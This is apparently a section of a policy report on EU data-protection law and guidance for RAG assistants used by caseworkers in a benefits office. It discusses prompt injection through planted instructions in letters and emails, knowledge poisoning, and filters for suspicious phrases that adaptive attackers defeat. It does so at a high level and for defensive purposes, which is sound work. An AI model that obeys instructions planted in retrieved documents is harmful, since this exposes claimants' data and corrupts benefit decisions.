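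Article 22 covers decisions based solely on automated processing, but it may apply even when a caseworker signs the refusal. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. By the same reasoning, an assistant's answer could count as the decision if caseworkers almost always follow it. To show that Article 22 does not apply, an office would need evidence that its caseworkers do overrule the assistant, and the trials of automation bias suggest that it should not assume they do.

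When data leaks, the legal test is whether the office's security was appropriate, given the risk, the available technology and the cost. In another 2023 case, the Court held that a successful attack does not by itself prove that security was inadequate, but that the organisation has to show it was appropriate. An office that gave its assistant access to every claimant's file and an email account, when the task required neither, would find this hard to show.

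### The German authorities' guidance

The DSK paper of October 2025 is specifically about RAG. It assumes a system that runs on the organisation's own computers, where the facts in an answer should come only from the documents and the model should supply only the language. DSK acknowledges in a footnote that current technology does not always achieve this.

On these assumptions, the authorities see advantages in RAG. Documents can supply facts that the model never learned, which reduces false statements about people. An organisation can replace or delete a wrong or outdated document, whereas the authorities consider correcting or deleting data inside a language model a largely unsolved problem. An organisation can also control which employees may search which documents, which it cannot do for what a model learned in training. For this reason the authorities accept that a RAG system may process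 even health data and criminal records, if it meets the legal requirements.

The paper states that incomplete or outdated data lead to wrong answers, so the organisation must regularly check that its documents are reliable, current and complete. It does not specify how often, or how a system should choose between two versions that the office has good reason to keep.

Two of its technical recommendations could make outdated answers more likely. The first is to remove headers, footers and page numbers before splitting a document into chunks, because they interfere with the text. In many official documents the header or footer contains the version and the date, so an office that follows this advice should first save both as separate data. The second is to instruct the model to answer only from the retrieved sources. This makes sense for a claimant's earnings, which the model cannot have learned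 in training. But the experiments by Ahmed and colleagues showed that, for general knowledge, such an instruction can make a model replace a correct answer with an outdated one.

According to the authorities, an organisation that connects a third party's database has to check that the use is lawful and that the data are suitable and correct. They consider that web search usually does not meet these requirements. Retrieved web text may make an answer look current without making it accurate, so they suggest that a system may have to rank internal and external sources differently.

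The paper is much weaker on planted instructions. It discusses knowledge poisoning, citing *PoisonedRAG*, and attacks that reveal whether a particular record is in the database, but it never mentions prompt injection. It advises against using documents from unknown or untrustworthy sources, on the grounds that the organisation could not otherwise meet its duties to inform people about the use of their data. This would also keep out many planted instructions, but a benefits office cannot follow the advice completely because it has to accept letters from strangers.

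DSK also warns that a model may combine the personal data it retrieves with what it learned about the same person in training, and so use the data for a purpose the person never expected. This privacy risk involves neither an attacker nor an outdated document, and the model's answer might not reveal what happened. The authorities ask organisations to look for effective measures at the design stage, but do not name any.

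### Barberá's report for the European Data Protection Board

*AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Barberá, 2025) covers language models in general. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data-protection authorities, commissioned the report from Isabel Barberá, an outside expert, at the Croatian authority's request (EDPB, 2025). According to its disclaimer, the report does not necessarily reflect the Board's official position, so an organisation cannot treat it as the Board's interpretation of the GDPR.

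In a single entry, Barberá warns that a poorly protected RAG system may leak data, follow planted instructions or return outdated or wrong documents, and that the resulting bad decisions may harm people. She lists these risks under security and pairs them with security measures: encryption, access control, staff training, monitoring and tests against known attacks. None of these measures would stop the retriever from returning last year's payslip, because the payslip is genuine and the caseworker is entitled to read it.

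Her report gives more useful advice for that case elsewhere. A separate entry on harm to people's fundamental rights covers inaccurate output and recommends regular audits and human review of sensitive decisions. She also recommends, in a passage on agents, limiting the material a model can draw on to relevant, up-to-date information. An office that read only the entry labelled as specific to RAG would miss this advice.

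Barberá writes that there are "currently no foolproof measures" against prompt injection. She suggests checking and filtering what users type, limiting its length and watching for unusual behaviour. These suggestions are better suited to attacks typed by users than to attacks hidden in documents. A limit on the length of questions, for instance, has no effect on instructions that arrive in an email.

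She also offers a method for ranking risks. The organisation rates probability and severity on four levels each and reads the overall risk from a grid. An unlikely harm counts as a very high risk if it is very significant, but as a medium risk if it is significant. Severity depends on criteria such as how vulnerable the people affected are, how many there are and whether the harm can be reversed. The claimant would rate high on vulnerability, since Barberá counts people who use social services among those who often need special protection. But a harm that affects fewer than 100 people gets the lowest rating for the number affected. An outdated payslip harms one person at a time, so an office that rated each case separately could underestimate a fault that affects every claimant who has changed jobs.

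### The European Data Protection Supervisor's orientations

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees the EU's own institutions, which are subject to a separate regulation with rules close to the GDPR's. Its *Generative AI and the EUDPR* (2025) gives these institutions practical advice and briefly covers both failures. Institutions should add controls against prompt injection, and those that use RAG have to test whether the system leaks personal data from its documents. They should also reconsider using a system if they cannot keep its output accurate. The document, published in October 2025, refers readers to separate EDPS guidance, then still forthcoming, for a full method of assessing risk.

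The worked examples are more informative than the general advice. In one, an institution that uses AI to summarise job applications makes sure the documents are up to date before the system processes them. Staff then compare every summary with the applicant's documents. The first step is essential because a faithful summary of an outdated CV would pass the second.

In another example, a chatbot gives false information about an employee's work history. The employee asks for a correction. The institution searches its databases, does not find the error and replies that it cannot correct it. The false information may have come from an outdated public source, or the model may have confused two people. The institution accepts the request only after the employee sends the full conversation, including the prompts. It then instructs the model not to repeat the statement.

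The refused claimant would have more difficulty than this employee. She never saw the conversation, because it was the caseworker who used the assistant. She could ask for a copy of her data under the GDPR's right of access, but the office may have deleted it. In a third EDPS example, an institution tells a person who asks for their conversations that it keeps them for only 30 days. Short retention protects privacy, but here it would destroy the evidence she needs. An office could reduce this conflict by storing the identifiers and versions of the retrieved documents with each decision until the time to appeal has passed, and deleting the rest of the conversation sooner.

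The EDPS's advice depends on staff using systems their institution has assessed. In June 2026, the EDPS warned about employees using AI tools without approval, according to Digital Watch's *EDPS warns Shadow AI creates hidden data protection risks* (2026). A caseworker who uploads a claimant's file to a private chatbot account bypasses the office's access controls and its checks on document dates.

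### More accurate or more exposed?

According to these documents, RAG can improve accuracy but also creates new risks. The law firm Osborne Clarke (2025), which drew on the DSK paper and EDPB guidance, lists accuracy, transparency and lawfulness among the benefits. The risks it lists include problems with data minimisation, purpose limitation, security and transfers to third parties.

Much of the apparent disagreement arises because the sources compare RAG with different things. DSK mostly compares it with a language model that has no documents, or one trained directly on the personal data. RAG is easier to correct and restrict than either. But without RAG, many offices would have a caseworker read the claimant's file. Compared with that, RAG adds an index, a model that may follow a planted instruction, and a search that may return the wrong year's payslip. The benefits office should compare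 RAG with a caseworker reading the file, since nobody proposes to train a model on its claimants' files.

All this guidance is expert judgement. It is good evidence of what regulators expect, and an organisation that ignores it will find it harder to defend itself after a complaint. But it seldom includes measurements, so it is poor evidence of how often either failure happens. Finding the same claim in several documents adds little support, since they draw on one another. For the risks specific to RAG, Barberá cites an EDPS report on technology trends from November 2024. According to MLex's *Emerging AI technologies pose risks for individual rights* (2024), that report used fictional scenarios to illustrate its six trends, including RAG.

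### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems as products and sets the strictest duties for those it classes as high-risk. These include systems that public authorities use to assess whether people are eligible for essential benefits. This category probably covers an assistant that helps a caseworker decide a claim, but not one that only explains the rules to the public.

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure throughout their life. The provider (the company that supplies the system) must state the system's accuracy in the instructions. For a RAG system, an accuracy figure measured before sale can soon be out of date. If the income limit changes on 1 April and the office does not update its pages, the assistant becomes less accurate even though the provider has changed nothing.

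Article 26 of the Act requires organisations that use a high-risk system, as the office does, to ensure that the input data they control are relevant to the system's purpose. The Act defines input data as what a system receives or acquires to produce its output, which should include retrieved documents. A payslip from a former job is hardly relevant to current income, although a court seems unlikely to rule on this before the duty applies. Barberá explains that public bodies must also assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they start using it.

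Article 15 requires resilience against outsiders who exploit a system's weaknesses to change its output. It names several attacks, including poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model fail. Its general wording is broad enough to cover indirect prompt injection, although it does not name that attack.

The claimant cannot yet rely on any of these duties. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems classed as high-risk because of their use, such as deciding on benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The GDPR applies in the meantime.

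### Security lists

Guidance from security specialists is more specific about attacks. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, put prompt injection first in its 2025 list of ten risks for applications built on language models. Other entries cover the disclosure of sensitive information, poisoned data, systems with more powers than they need, and weaknesses in embeddings and the databases that store them. Both DSK and Barberá cite OWASP. The list has no entry for outdated documents, and the closest is a general one on misinformation.

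The position is similar in the United States, where NIST's guide covers indirect prompt injection in detail but is limited to attacks. The guide is voluntary, and NIST is a standards body rather than a data-protection authority, so the guide gives the claimant no rights. A benefits office that followed only the security lists could be well protected against planted pages but still have no procedure for handling outdated ones.

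### How well researchers have tested the recommended measures

A review of research on privacy in RAG makes it possible to check the official advice against the evidence. Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, examined 72 papers and gave each protective measure two scores between 0 and 1. The first reflects how much attention the measure has received: a paper counts 2 if it implements the measure or devotes a section to it, 1 if it discusses it and 0.5 if it only mentions it. The second score, maturity, is the average of three shares:

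$$\text{maturity}=\frac{r+g+d}{3}$$

Here r is the share of papers on the measure that publish their code, g the share that test on more than one dataset, and d the share that discuss running costs or delays. For example, five papers proposed differential privacy, which adds random noise to protect the source documents. One published its code, three used more than one dataset and none discussed running costs or delays, so the measure's maturity is (0.2 + 0.6 + 0)/3 = 0.27.

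| Measure | Attention | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Removing or masking personal data in the documents | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| Restricting access to the database of embeddings | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| Running the language model locally | 0.58 | 0.13 |
| Encrypting the documents | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Filtering text to stop prompt injection | 0.12 | 0.00 |

All five appear in some form in the European guidance, and none scores above 0.25. Access control is central to the German authorities' favourable view of confidentiality, but the eight papers that propose access control for the database scored the equivalent of 4 out of 24.

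The score describes research papers on RAG, not how well access control works, so it is not a good reason to doubt a measure that organisations have used in ordinary databases for decades. It does mean that an office will find little published evidence on what access control costs in a RAG system, or on whether it still works once documents are split into chunks. Bodea and colleagues also found much less research on unauthorised employees than on leaks to a system's ordinary users, although a benefits office has to prevent both.

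The zero for prompt injection makes the position look worse than it is. It rests on a single paper on text filtering, and the researchers searched for papers in July 2025 and accepted preprints only if they were more than a year old. That rule would exclude a preprint of CaMeL, which appeared in 2025 and has since done well in tests. An office that relies on a filter for suspicious phrases still has little reason for confidence, because attackers who adapt have easily defeated such filters.

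Removing personal data has received the most attention of the five measures. It works for GOV.UK Chat, which answers from public rules, but it suits a caseworker's AI assistant less well, because that assistant has to match a payslip to the right person. Bodea and colleagues add that removing data early can make retrieval and answers worse, while removing it later exposes the private text to more of the system.

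Barberá recommends several layers of defence, so that one failure does not expose everything. This is sensible, but the review by Bodea and colleagues found no experiments that tested protective measures in sequence. Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues' test of three combined layers begins to fill this gap. Bodea and colleagues also found very few tests on live systems, and only 24% of the papers they reviewed discussed practical matters such as speed or cost.

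No score covers the German authorities' main demand about outdated documents, which is that organisations check them regularly. Bodea and colleagues define privacy as protection against improper disclosure and attacks, so their review doesn't cover a genuine payslip that an authorised caseworker reads and misunderstands. Under the GDPR, accuracy is as much a part of data protection as confidentiality. An office that wants evidence on how to meet that duty has to look to research on retrieval, such as Prior and colleagues' test of date filters. That test used laws rather than personal records, and a claimant's payslips rarely have an official expiry date.
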